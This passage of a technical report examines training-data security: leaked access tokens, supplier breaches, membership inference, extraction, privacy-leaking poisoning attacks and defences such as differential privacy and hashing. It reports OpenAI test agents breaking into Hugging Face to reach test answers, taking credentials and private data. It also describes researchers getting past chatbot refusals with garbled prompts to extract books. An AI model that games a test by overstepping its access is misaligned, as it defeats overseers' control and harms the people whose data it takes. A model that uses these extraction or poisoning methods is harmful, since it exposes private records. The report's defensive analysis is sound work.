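**Intruders** can get the same powers from a stolen or carelessly published key. In July 2020, someone at Microsoft's AI research division put a link to a storage account in a public code repository so that visitors could download open image-recognition models. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by Wiz, the security company that found the link, it opened the whole account, including 38 terabytes of private files, and let anyone read, overwrite or delete files. The link would have worked until 2051 if Microsoft had not disabled it in June 2023.

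An attacker could have replaced the models that visitors were downloading, but nobody has shown that this happened. Microsoft (2023) said that the link had exposed no customer data and that customers faced no risk, but it did not say whether anyone had changed a file. One of Microsoft's scanners had detected the link too, but the company wrongly treated the result as a false alarm.

Later in 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched public code for access tokens to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports that they found 1,681 working tokens, 655 of which had write permission. The tokens gave them write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads. To prove the access was real, they created a test model repository under the name of Meta's Llama organisation.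 They report no changes to any dataset. They checked what each token allowed, but not whether anyone else had already used it.

Such tokens are still being exposed. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, counted 237 that could write to Hugging Face, though the researchers changed nothing. A developer who downloads a public dataset therefore depends on everyone who can write to it, and on how well each of them protects their tokens.

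### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious known intrusion of this kind was also at Hugging Face, where AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into production systems in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, which they had guessed Hugging Face might hold.

Besides reaching the answers, the agents obtained production credentials, read rows from private datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also had the credentials of 14 users whose accounts could write to the platform.

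Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published within days, reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, more detailed statement. By then Hugging Face had found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and that the intrusion had affected no other customer-facing datasets.

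The agents did write to the platform. OpenAI says they used a public dataset repository to store private data they had taken from elsewhere. If the repository belonged to someone else, this was an unauthorised change to a dataset, though its purpose was storage rather than poisoning. They also modified a private code repository, but the change never became part of the released software. Nobody has reported that they altered the examples in a dataset others were using for training.

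That is only partly reassuring. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that Hugging Face's findings are limited to the logs and machines it examined. For example, the company found no sign of agents writing to its database from the machines it checked, but this does not establish that they never did. The agents' goal probably mattered too, since they wanted to copy answers and changing other people's data would not have helped them. An attacker who wanted to poison popular datasets would have had a use for the same credentials.

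### How often does tampering happen?

Confirmed tampering with training data is very rare. None of the cases above includes proof that someone altered stored examples to change a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite no inside attack on a frontier developer's data, though they had strong reason to.

Some of this rarity may be real, because criminals have easier ways to make money and an insider risks prosecution for a result that may be hard to predict. But an attacker would try not to be noticed, and many organisations do not keep the records that would reveal an attack.

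The Microsoft link shows how records can be missing. Wiz explains that people could create this type of link on their own computers, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would not record that it existed. An administrator who wanted to see how the link was used had to turn on logging for that storage account and pay extra. Azure also kept combined activity figures, but only for 93 days by default, and the link was public for nearly three years. An investigator who started in June 2023 with only those figures could have learned nothing about the first two and a half years.

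Even when logs exist, reading them takes time. In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still discovering older cases of misbehaving agents as it went through its records. Some agents had sent training data to outside services. The company expected the investigation to take months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Most of these may be unrelated to training data, but someone has to examine them to find out.

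Logs help least when the attacker has authorised access. In the invented store, the contractor's 300 changes would appear as ordinary edits by an authorised account, on a day when other reviewers might have made thousands. To spot them, the developer would need a copy of the old labels and a reason to check that contractor's work. If all the reviewers shared one account, even the old labels would not show who had made the changes.

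## How does training data leak?

Copying data leaves less evidence than altering it, because the files and their hashes don't change. Access controls on the store can stop an attacker from copying the data, but not from recovering some of it by querying the trained model.

### Data copied through a supplier

In October 2026 an attacker stole data from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, through one of its suppliers. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company had shared a storage bucket (an online folder) with Fireworks, a firm that trains and runs models for other companies. Fireworks exposed the access key, and the attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions.

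The key let the attacker read the records but not change them. But a few records contained working credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. These gave the attacker access to some of the company's other tools, which held more credentials. On October 29 the attacker used a stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that supplies extensions to Cursor users. Up to 5,000 people may have downloaded it in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed it.

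Cursor had permission to train on the stolen records, most of which dated from 2025, but it does not say that it did. It describes the bucket as storage for "historical offline analysis" and says the theft affected fewer than 0.05% of users.

Fireworks had two breaches of its own that month. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that the attackers took customers' datasets, billing records and credentials. Some of those datasets may have been training data, but others were not. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes the loss of chat transcripts that Notion, a workplace software company, had sent to Fireworks for classification. Notion's first check, on November 2, had found only synthetic test data. A week later, Notion was contacting affected customers, who made up less than 1% of its workspaces.

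Another leak that month happened without a stolen key. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found an open storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. This was also user data, and nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor copied it. But user data can later become training data. All 10 million conversations in the invented store began as chat logs, and every earlier copy of them can leak too.

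### Live keys in public datasets

A dataset can also contain secrets that its publisher does not know about. Ayrey, of Truffle Security, described a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a total of 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files. The team found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

The team copied about 815,000 dataset repositories, including every branch, and converted compressed and binary files into text. It then ran TruffleHog, the company's own scanner, which looks for strings in the format of a known type of key and checks with the service whether the key is valid. Processing did not finish cleanly for about 145,000 repositories, so the true total is probably higher. One copy of the post is dated June 1, 2026, but the text must have been finished later, because it mentions the intrusion into Hugging Face, which Hugging Face disclosed on July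 16.

Fewer than 1% of the datasets contained a live key, but these included some of the most important ones. The Stack (a large collection of computer code) and its copies held 51,571 keys. The Dolma family, which includes the data behind Olmo 3, held 28,110. Many of the keys open nothing of value. Half of the MongoDB databases the team could measure were no bigger than 2.8 megabytes, and their names often suggested tutorials. But one key gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information, which Ayrey estimates covers 3.7% of the world's population.

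Some of the keys would let a thief change training data. The scan found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and another 70 had administrative rights over an organisation. Most had leaked somewhere else before a crawler collected them, but owners had accidentally published 63 in their own datasets. One of these owners administered several organisations that publish pre-training data, so anyone who found the token in that dataset could have used it to alter similar datasets. Another 223 tokens gave full write access to code repositories on GitHub. An attacker could use one to add poisoned code to a trusted project, and that code could end up in the next code dataset.

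Chat logs are a newer source of leaked keys. Someone pasted a key for Infura, a blockchain service, into a ChatGPT conversation that ended up in a public dataset. People copied that dataset into others until 1,131 datasets contained the same working key. The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their training data private, so outsiders can't tell how many working keys it contains.

### What the model keeps

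Leakage through the model depends on memorisation, in which the weights store particular training data. Someone can then learn from the model itself whether it trained on that data, and in the strongest cases the model can repeat the text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. The range is wide partly because memorisation is hard to measure, since a failed attempt to extract a passage does not show that the model hasn't memorised it.

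Larger models memorise more, and all models memorise repeated text more readily, according to the review of earlier work in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The same review describes early experiments that recovered hundreds of exact passages, including some that were rare and sensitive. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy techniques, adds that models tend to memorise rare or unique classes of data, which makes people in minority groups easier targets.

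### Membership inference

Finding out whether a model was trained on a given record can cause harm even if the model never repeats a word of it. For example, if a clinic fine-tuned a chatbot on its patients' messages, proof that a person's message was in the training set would show that the person was a patient.

Models usually predict text they have trained on better than text they have not. The simplest attack therefore measures the model's loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly, and guesses "member" if the loss is low enough. But some texts are easy for any model. A standard legal notice will have a low loss whether or not it was in the training data. One remedy, which *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) includes among the standard methods, is to compare the target with a second model, called a reference model:

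score(x) = loss of the reference model on x − loss of the target model on x

The attacker guesses that x was in the training data if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold identifies more training examples but produces more false positives. For this reason, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

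Suppose an attacker tests 5,000 conversations from the invented store and 5,000 that were never in it, and sets the threshold so that only 5 of the outside conversations, or 0.1%, score above it. If 250 of the stored conversations also score above it, the true-positive rate is 5%. Although that rate is low, 250 of the 255 flagged conversations were in the store, so each flag is strong evidence that a conversation was stored.

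The same attack is much less reliable when members are rare. If only 1,000 of a million conversations were in the store, it would flag about 50 members and 999 others, so fewer than one in twenty flagged conversations would be members.

Researchers generally find membership inference difficult against large language models. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) attributes this to the enormous size of the training sets and the close resemblance between the text inside them and the text outside. If ten websites carry nearly the same news story and the crawl collected only one copy, the model may predict all ten equally well. Fine-tuning makes the attack easier, so in the invented store, a conversation in a small fine-tuning set is probably more exposed than one of the 70 million pages in the web crawl. An attacker who can also poison the data may be able to make the attack more likely to succeed, as the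 next section explains.

Measuring an attack's success against a commercial model is hard because outsiders seldom know for certain which records were in the training data, so they may have no way to check their guesses.

### Extraction

Extraction recovers the training text itself. In the usual test, researchers take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. If it does this for 13 passages out of 1,000, the extraction rate is 1.3%.

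*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports tests of several open models on about 1,000 passages each, with ten attempts per passage. Olmo 3 gave the exact continuation in 1.3% of attempts. Another model, Comma, did so in 0.9% of attempts for passages that occurred once in its training data and 48.5% for passages that occurred at least ten times. Only 26 passages were in the second group, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is very large.

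If text from the invented store's conversations could be extracted at the same 0.9% rate as passages Comma was trained on only once, an attacker who tried one passage from each of the 10 million conversations would succeed about 90,000 times. However, the attacker would need to know the first half of every passage, and some of the recovered text would be stock phrases that any model could guess.

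Guessing can also distort measurements of extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test in which capable models reproduced training passages and similar passages they had not trained on at essentially the same rate, because they were copying text already in the prompt. If the test had covered only training passages, a high success rate would have looked like extraction. The paper proposes measuring how readily the model produces comparable text it never trained on, and counting a passage as extracted only if the model is more likely to produce it than that comparison would predict.

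Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each chatbot the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If its answer roughly matched the book's next words, they kept asking for more until the chatbot refused or reached the end, or their budget ran out.

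Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the original request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team sent thousands of garbled versions of it, with odd capitals or symbols in place of letters, until one worked. Claude needed far fewer attempts than GPT-4.1.

The team measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that appears in the output in long, almost exact stretches. If a book has 80,000 words and the matching stretches add up to 20,000, the recall is 25%. Short matches count for nothing, since they could be coincidence. The best-known results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

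| Model | Garbled requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. The team mainly chose books that an earlier study found another model had heavily memorised, and most of its experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel probably appears many times in a web crawl, in whole or in part, so the results provide little evidence about whether a private conversation that appears once would leak.

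All four models are old, but newer ones also memorise. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, after finding that frontier models could reproduce its reference answers almost word for word.

### Protecting the store

Encryption scrambles files so that only someone with the decryption key can read them. It protects the data on a stolen disk, but many cloud services automatically decrypt files for any account with permission to read them. This kind of encryption would not have stopped an attacker who had a valid access key, as Cursor's attacker did.

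Separate key custody partly closes this gap. The developer keeps the decryption keys in a different system, under different administrators, so that someone who can copy the files still cannot read them. However, training may stop if the key service fails, and the data is lost if the keys are lost. Separate custody also helps less with suppliers, who need access to both the files and the keys to do their work and can expose both.

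Narrow read permissions limit what a thief can get from any one account. In the invented store, a labelling contractor might see only the 300 conversations assigned that week, and an engineer cleaning web pages might have no access to conversations at all. Permissions can also expire, or work only from certain computers. After its breach, Cursor extended network restrictions so that a stolen credential would be harder to use from elsewhere. These restrictions slow researchers down, because they have to request access to data they could once just open. At least one program, the one that trains the model, still has to read everything in the snapshot.

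Scanning a dataset for secrets such as keys and passwords reduces the damage when a copy leaks. Ayrey calls it the cheapest step before publishing a dataset, and Hugging Face scans every public upload with TruffleHog and emails the owner about any working key. Many owners do nothing, which is a large part of why so many keys still worked. For paying enterprise customers, Hugging Face therefore automatically cancels any of its own tokens that it finds. Cancelling a key is the only complete fix, since deleting it from one version leaves it in older versions and in other people's copies. Scanners also work best on keys with a recognisable format and can easily miss a password in an ordinary sentence.

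Personal details are harder to remove than keys. A developer can delete names and addresses, but Oualha warns that someone may still identify people by linking the remaining details to another dataset. For example, a conversation that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a job title may identify someone without naming them.

### Why encrypting the store does not protect the model

A training program has to decrypt documents before the model can learn from them. Anything the model memorises is kept in its weights, which it uses to answer users' questions without opening the store. The store's keys and permissions therefore do not control access to memorised text. Even if the developer destroyed every copy of the store, the model could still reproduce a page from the licensed archive.

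Encrypting the weights would not help either, because the developer must decrypt them to run the model. Refusals and output filters can block leaks when the model responds, and GPT-4.1's refusals seem to have limited the *Harry Potter* extraction to the first chapter. But they have to catch every attempt, and Ahmed and colleagues got past Claude's safeguards with random spelling changes. Controls that change what the model memorises are more dependable.

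### Removing duplicates

The figures for Comma are a reason to remove repeated text before training. Developers already do this to save computing time and improve their models, so it takes little extra work. It is harder to find near-copies, such as the same article with a different headline, without deleting documents that only look alike.

Duplicates can also return when a developer cleans two datasets separately and then combines them, since both may contain the same text. The Infura key shows how widely one string can spread. Repetition can also be deliberate, as in the Olmo 3 example, where the best pages appear seven times. The Comma test had only 36 passages that occurred between two and nine times, too few to show how much risk that much repetition adds.

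Removing duplicates from training data lowers the average risk of leakage, but it does not protect text that was already unique. It also guarantees no limit on the risk to any particular person.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does give such a limit. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and S any set of models it might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

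Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Epsilon (ε) measures the privacy loss. Developers set δ very low, usually well below one divided by the number of records. If ε and δ were both zero, the record would have no effect, and the model could not learn anything from its data.

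Suppose that training without Maria's conversation would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that gives out her phone number. The table shows how high that chance could rise if the developer included her conversation. The last column gives the highest true-positive rate that any membership inference attack could reach at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Both calculations omit δ.

| ε | Chance of a model that gives out the number | Highest true-positive rate |
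|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 in a million | 2.0% |
| 8 | 2,981 in a million | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may succeed much less often. But they apply to every attack, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by people who have the weights. At ε = 8 the limit on membership inference is so high that it guarantees almost no protection, even if the method still helps in practice. Readers therefore learn very little about the guarantee when a developer advertises differential privacy without giving ε.

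At each training step, the usual method calculates how each example would change the weights, caps the size of each change, adds the changes together and mixes in random noise before updating the model. No single example can then have a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so ε grows as training goes on.

Handling examples one by one makes training slower, and the noise makes the model less accurate. Accuracy drops most on rare facts, because a fact found in only a few records resembles the private details that the noise is meant to hide. Larger batches reduce the harm from noise but need more computing power.

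The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each conversation is a record and Maria has had ten, the limit for all ten together is 10ε. At ε = 1, this raises the multiplier from 2.7 to about 22,000. The same happens if the store holds ten copies of one conversation, so a developer should remove duplicates before training. Counting all of a user's conversations as one record would apply the limit of ε to Maria's ten together, but it requires more noise for the same ε. Even then, the guarantee would not hide something about her that forty of her colleagues had also told the chatbot.

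A developer could reduce the drawbacks of differential privacy by training normally on the web crawl and licensed archive, then using it only when fine-tuning on users' conversations. The guarantee would cover the users but not the archive's publishers, and the model might still reproduce text from the publishers' books.

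## How can poisoned data expose other people's records?

Anyone with a chatbot account can add conversations to the invented store, but no user can read anyone else's. An attacker may still be able to obtain other users' records by adding poisoned conversations, because some kinds of poison make a model leak records that other people supplied. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of attack. The idea came from cryptography, where someone who can alter an encrypted message can sometimes use that ability to decrypt it.

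### Making a record stand out

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether an image classifier was trained on a victim's photo of a ship. The attacker needs the victim's copy to make as large a difference to the model as possible. Adding more copies would reveal nothing, because the model would then classify the photo equally well with or without the victim's copy.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore added mislabelled copies of the target example to the training data. If several copies of a ship photo are labelled "frog", a model trained on only those copies will have almost no confidence that the photo shows a ship. If the victim's correctly labelled copy is also in the data, the model has to learn it as an exception. For one ship photo, models trained without mislabelled copies were at least 99.98% confident of the right answer, whether or not they had trained on the photo. With 16 mislabelled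 copies added, confidence in the right answer was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had also trained on the correctly labelled photo, and between 0% and 2.4% for models that had not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that the correctly labelled photo was in the training data.

The team tried this on 250 photos from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With eight mislabelled copies of each photo added, membership inference correctly identified 59% of the photos that were in the training set, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, up from 7% without poison. The eight copies of any one photo made up about 0.03% of the training set. To save computing time, the team attacked all 250 photos at once, which took up to 4,000 poisoned images and cut the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%. A developer might notice that drop, but an attacker targeting one photo would need far less poison.

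The attack most harmed the records that had been safest. Among the 5% of photos that were hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. For the most exposed 5%, the rate was already 73% and hardly changed. Ordinary records are normally safer than rare ones, but an attacker who can poison the data can make an ordinary record behave like a rare one. Similar-looking photos also worked in place of exact copies, with a true-positive rate lower by a factor of less than 1.6.

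Plain text has no labels to falsify, so an attacker poisons a language model's training data by pairing the words before a secret with a false continuation. Tramèr and colleagues hid random six-digit numbers in about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small models on it. They ranked all one million possible numbers by how readily the model predicted each one. Poisoning reduced the median number of guesses needed to reach the right number from 9,018 to 230, but only when the attacker had also chosen the passage in which the victim's secret appeared. When the attacker could only add poison, the typical number of guesses fell by a factor of about three and a half. The attacker also had to know more than about six words of the text just before the secret.

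Later work moved from guessing secrets to making the model produce them. In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) poisoned the training data with a few dozen harmless-looking sentences to extract personal details such as credit card numbers. Their success rates were above 10% and sometimes reached 50%.

### Secrets in a known format

Suppose Maria once told the chatbot her phone number, and the attacker can guess the sentence she used but not the digits. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on such secrets. The poison repeats the sentence with random wrong numbers and is prepared so that ordinary training makes the model less likely to predict those numbers.

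The name comes from picturing the model's loss on each possible number as the height of the ground. The poison raises the ground all around Maria's number, while her own conversation lowers it at that number. A model would normally learn that any plausible number can follow such a sentence, but the poisoned model can fit Maria's record only by memorising her number.

The researchers tested nine language models with between 82 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100 made-up secrets, such as social security and credit card numbers, in the training data and trained the models for 20 passes over it. The attack worked best with about 100 poisoned examples per secret. Fewer had little effect, and 500 or more weakened it. At that rate, 100 secrets would take 10,000 poisoned examples. The largest models were trained on only about 51,000 ordinary examples, so about one in six of their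 training examples would have been poisoned.

| Training data | Secrets with probability above 10% | Secrets with probability above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0–15%, depending on the model | 0–1% |
| Poisoned | 92–100% | 54–100% |

These probabilities are the model's chances of completing the sentence with the right number. At 10%, an attacker who asked ten times would have about a 65% chance of seeing the right number at least once, though it would be mixed in with wrong ones.

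Al Mamun and colleagues summarise this as leakage of up to 86% on language models, but 86% is not the maximum at any threshold they report. It may come from the share of secrets with a probability above 30%, which averages 86% across the nine models. Poisoning greatly increased leakage in every model they tried.

They also tested a stronger attacker who can change the training procedure itself, and this raised almost every secret's probability above 50%. Few outsiders could do that to a central store, but the attack matters here because they used it to test differential privacy.

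### Collecting other users' questions

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attacker who has no particular victim and wants to collect as many of the other contributors' questions as possible. This attacker knows only the general subject of the fine-tuning data, such as mathematics, and sees only the text the finished model produces.

The poisoned examples look like ordinary chatbot use. In each one, someone asks for a question on some topic and receives one. These examples train the model to answer such requests with questions like those in its training data. When the attacker later requests questions on hundreds of other topics, the model returns some of other people's questions from the training data.

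Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,040 examples. They sampled an average of 100 answers per topic and counted how many training questions appeared almost word for word. On a set of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 0.04% before fine-tuning, so it could rarely have produced them by chance. Fine-tuning on clean data raised the share to 2.38%, or roughly 120 questions. Adding 50 poisoned examples, about 1% of the data, raised it to 8.84%, or roughly 445 questions.

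This was the largest percentage-point rise reported with 50 poisoned examples, and some other results were much weaker. On the same questions, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.31% to 2.79%. On a second dataset, which included programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B leaked slightly less with 50 poisoned examples than with none. On a third, made up of short general and financial questions, 100 poisoned examples reduced leakage in two of the four models.

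Adding clean data did not weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples, Qwen2.5-7B leaked between 6.5% and 7.5% of the mathematics questions whether the dataset held 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. This resembles Souly and colleagues' finding about backdoors, though over a much smaller range of sizes. Sending ten times as many queries had a larger effect, raising the share of questions leaked from 6.48% to 19.31%.

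In these tests the attacker wrote both sides of each poisoned exchange. Users of the invented store's chatbot write only their own side, a case Furukawa and Oprea also tested. With 100 poisoned examples, Qwen2.5-14B leaked 3.49% of the mathematics questions when the attacker wrote only the user's side, compared with 8.44% when the attacker wrote both. The lower figure is more relevant to the invented store, and it is not far above the 2.38% that leaked with no attack.

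### Can a filter catch the poison?

Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with the 5,040 harmless ones and tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge. They scored each by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that are flagged).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

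The score combines precision and recall, so a perfect filter scores 1 and a filter that is poor on either measure scores low. The best detector scored 0.378, with a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%. Those figures are consistent with catching 38 of 98 distinct poisoned examples and wrongly flagging 65 harmless ones. The language model judge caught about 4% of the poisoned examples.

Even the best filter would have left about 60 poisoned examples in the data, and 50 were enough for the attack on Qwen2.5-14B. The detectors also had an advantage in the test, because the researchers knew that about 2% of the data was poisoned and set them to flag 2%. A real developer would not know how much of the data was poisoned.

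Counting repeated prompts would have been simpler and might have detected the poison better, because the poison covered only five topics and apparently used the same wording for every request on a topic. The attacker could respond by varying the wording.

A change to the training method worked better than any of the filters. Developers can train the model to predict only the answers in its fine-tuning data, not the questions. The model still uses the victims' questions as context but isn't directly trained to reproduce them. With 100 poisoned examples, this cut the share of mathematics questions that Qwen2.5-7B leaked from 6.48% to 1.70%, compared with 1.19% for clean data trained in the same way. Poisoning still increased the number of paraphrased questions in the model's output. The method also doesn't protect private details in the answers, such as a user's address that a chatbot repeats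 in a letter it drafts.

### Does differential privacy hold?

Differential privacy's guarantee holds for every possible dataset, including one full of poisoned records. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it therefore limits leakage even when an attacker has supplied part of the data. Turning Maria's record into an outlier does little to help the attacker, because the training method limits the effect of outliers too.

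Al Mamun and colleagues tested this on one small model, GPT-2 Small, with a single nine-digit number as the secret. With differential privacy, the poisoned model never produced the number when prompted. They then tried a second attack that doesn't need the model to produce the number. The attacker measures the model's loss on each candidate number and on slightly altered versions of it, then picks the candidate whose loss differs most from the loss on its altered versions.

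| ε | Model's loss on ordinary text | Rank of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | 51st to 100th |
| 100 | 4.01 | 51st to 100th |
| 500 | 3.76 | 6th to 50th |
| Infinite | 3.20 | 2nd to 5th |
| Infinite | 1.90 | 1st |
| Infinite | 0.71 | 1st |

The last three rows differ in how much noise training added, but in all three it was too little to give a finite ε, so there was no privacy guarantee. The attack ranked the true number first only in models trained without such a guarantee.

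Al Mamun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that differential privacy as currently deployed does not stop the attack. They argue that it limits a record's effect on the model's weights but not on the shape of the loss landscape. This is mistaken because the loss depends on the weights, and the privacy guarantee covers everything that anyone can work out from the weights. The experiment shows that training with a little noise is not the same as training with a meaningful privacy budget.

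The ranks at ε = 10 and ε = 100 are very weak evidence of partial success. In both cases the true number stood out less than the average wrong one. A below-average candidate can make the top 100 only if the list is short, here a few hundred candidates at most, whereas a nine-digit number has a billion possible values.

The protection that differential privacy offers at a given ε depends on how many possibilities the attacker has to choose from. For a random nine-digit number, the formal limit is quite strong at ε = 10. Ignoring δ, the chance of naming the number on the first guess is at most e^10 divided by a billion, or about 22 in a million. This limit becomes meaningless at an ε of about 21, where it passes 100%. Against membership inference, where the attacker chooses between only two answers, an ε of 10 gives almost no guarantee.

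The second attack also needs unusual access, because the attacker must submit an exact text and get back the model's loss on it, and most chatbots return only their answers. Someone with the model's weights could measure the loss directly. Testing all billion numbers would take billions of measurements, but it would be easy to test every four-digit code or a list of 200 suspects.

The researchers have stronger evidence that differential privacy makes the model less useful. At ε = 10, the model's loss on ordinary text was 4.81, compared with 0.68 for a clean model trained with almost no noise, so it would have been nearly useless. However, this result comes from one small model in one set-up, and the effect can be smaller. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studied models that make predictions from a table of records placed in the prompt. Poisoning the table raised the true-positive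 rate of membership inference from 9.9% to 75.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Replacing the table with a differentially private substitute brought the attack without poison close to chance. The substitute reduced average accuracy from 76.7% to 71.2% at ε = 10, and to 55.6% at ε = 1, when guessing would give 50%.

### When cleaning the data causes the leak

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) found in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that removing duplicates, a step meant to protect privacy, can itself reveal who is in the training data.

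Some deduplication programs delete every copy of a record when they find a match. An attacker who suspects that a certain record is in the store can submit a copy of it and test whether the finished model was trained on that copy. If it wasn't, the program probably found the record in the store and deleted both copies. In tests on CIFAR-10, one planted image per target was enough to identify 99.6% of the targets that were in the store, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When the program kept one copy of each match, the share identified fell to 45.6%. Against a program that also looked for near-copies and kept one, eight planted images raised that share to 96.0%.

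Planted records can also weaken a differential privacy guarantee if the developer cleans the data before training. The guarantee compares two datasets that differ by one record, but after cleaning they may differ by more. If Maria's conversation causes the cleaning program to delete eight near-copies that an attacker planted, her presence changes the training set by eight records. An advertised ε of 1 then becomes 8, and the multiplier e^ε rises from 2.7 to 2,981. The developer has to include cleaning in the privacy analysis, which is harder than applying the usual formula to training alone.

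Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because repeated text leaks much more even without an attack. They warn that defences against poisoning can leak information in the same way if they discard contributions for being too similar. In one system where several participants train a shared model, such a defence let an attacker tell with 85% accuracy whether a particular participant had joined. Without the information leaked by the defence, even an unusually well-informed attacker reached only 67.5%.

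### How realistic are these attacks?

All of these results come from researchers' experiments, mostly with small models or small datasets. To expose Maria's phone number, an attacker would have to know that she had given it to the chatbot and roughly how she had phrased it. The data-only attack also relied on a stand-in model with the same architecture as the target, and the developer would have to train on about 100 poisoned examples aimed at her alone. Training made 20 passes over the data, which made memorisation more likely, whereas a web page in a pre-training run may get only one.

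Secrets with a fixed format, such as phone and card numbers, are the easiest for an attacker to target and for a developer to remove. A program that replaces them with placeholders before training would leave none for this attack to find. It would miss a secret that Maria had told in her own words, but the attacker would also find it much harder to list the possible versions of that secret.

Furukawa and Oprea's attacker needs to know much less, but has to get data into a small fine-tuning set. If the developer of the invented store picked 5,000 of the 10 million conversations at random, an attacker would have to contribute about 100,000 conversations to expect 50 in the sample. But developers usually select for quality and subject, so an attacker who wrote clear conversations about the right subject might need far fewer. The risk is greater for an organisation that fine-tunes on nearly everything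 it receives, such as a hospital with a few thousand patient messages, because almost any message a patient sent would be used to train the model.

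## What do hashes and signatures prove about a dataset?

Hashes and signatures can expose changes to stored data, such as the contractor's relabelling of 300 refusals in the invented store. A poisoned conversation enters the store by the ordinary route, so the attacker doesn't have to change anything already there. Hashes and signatures are an old and reliable method, but they work only if the developer hashes the right things and runs the check every time.

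### Checking a snapshot

Suppose the developer has just finished a snapshot of all 100 million documents. A program computes a hash of each one, usually with SHA-256, a standard function whose output is always 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, but there are practical ways to do this for MD5, an older function. An attacker could prepare a harmless file and a poisoned file with the same MD5 hash, submit the harmless one, and later replace it with the poisoned one. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, complained that training data rarely came with more than an MD5 hash on a website.

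The program should hash each document's label and metadata along with its text, because otherwise the contractor's relabelling would not change any of the hashes. It then lists the documents and their hashes in a manifest with a version number. The hashes alone take up 3.2 gigabytes. The developer then signs the manifest.

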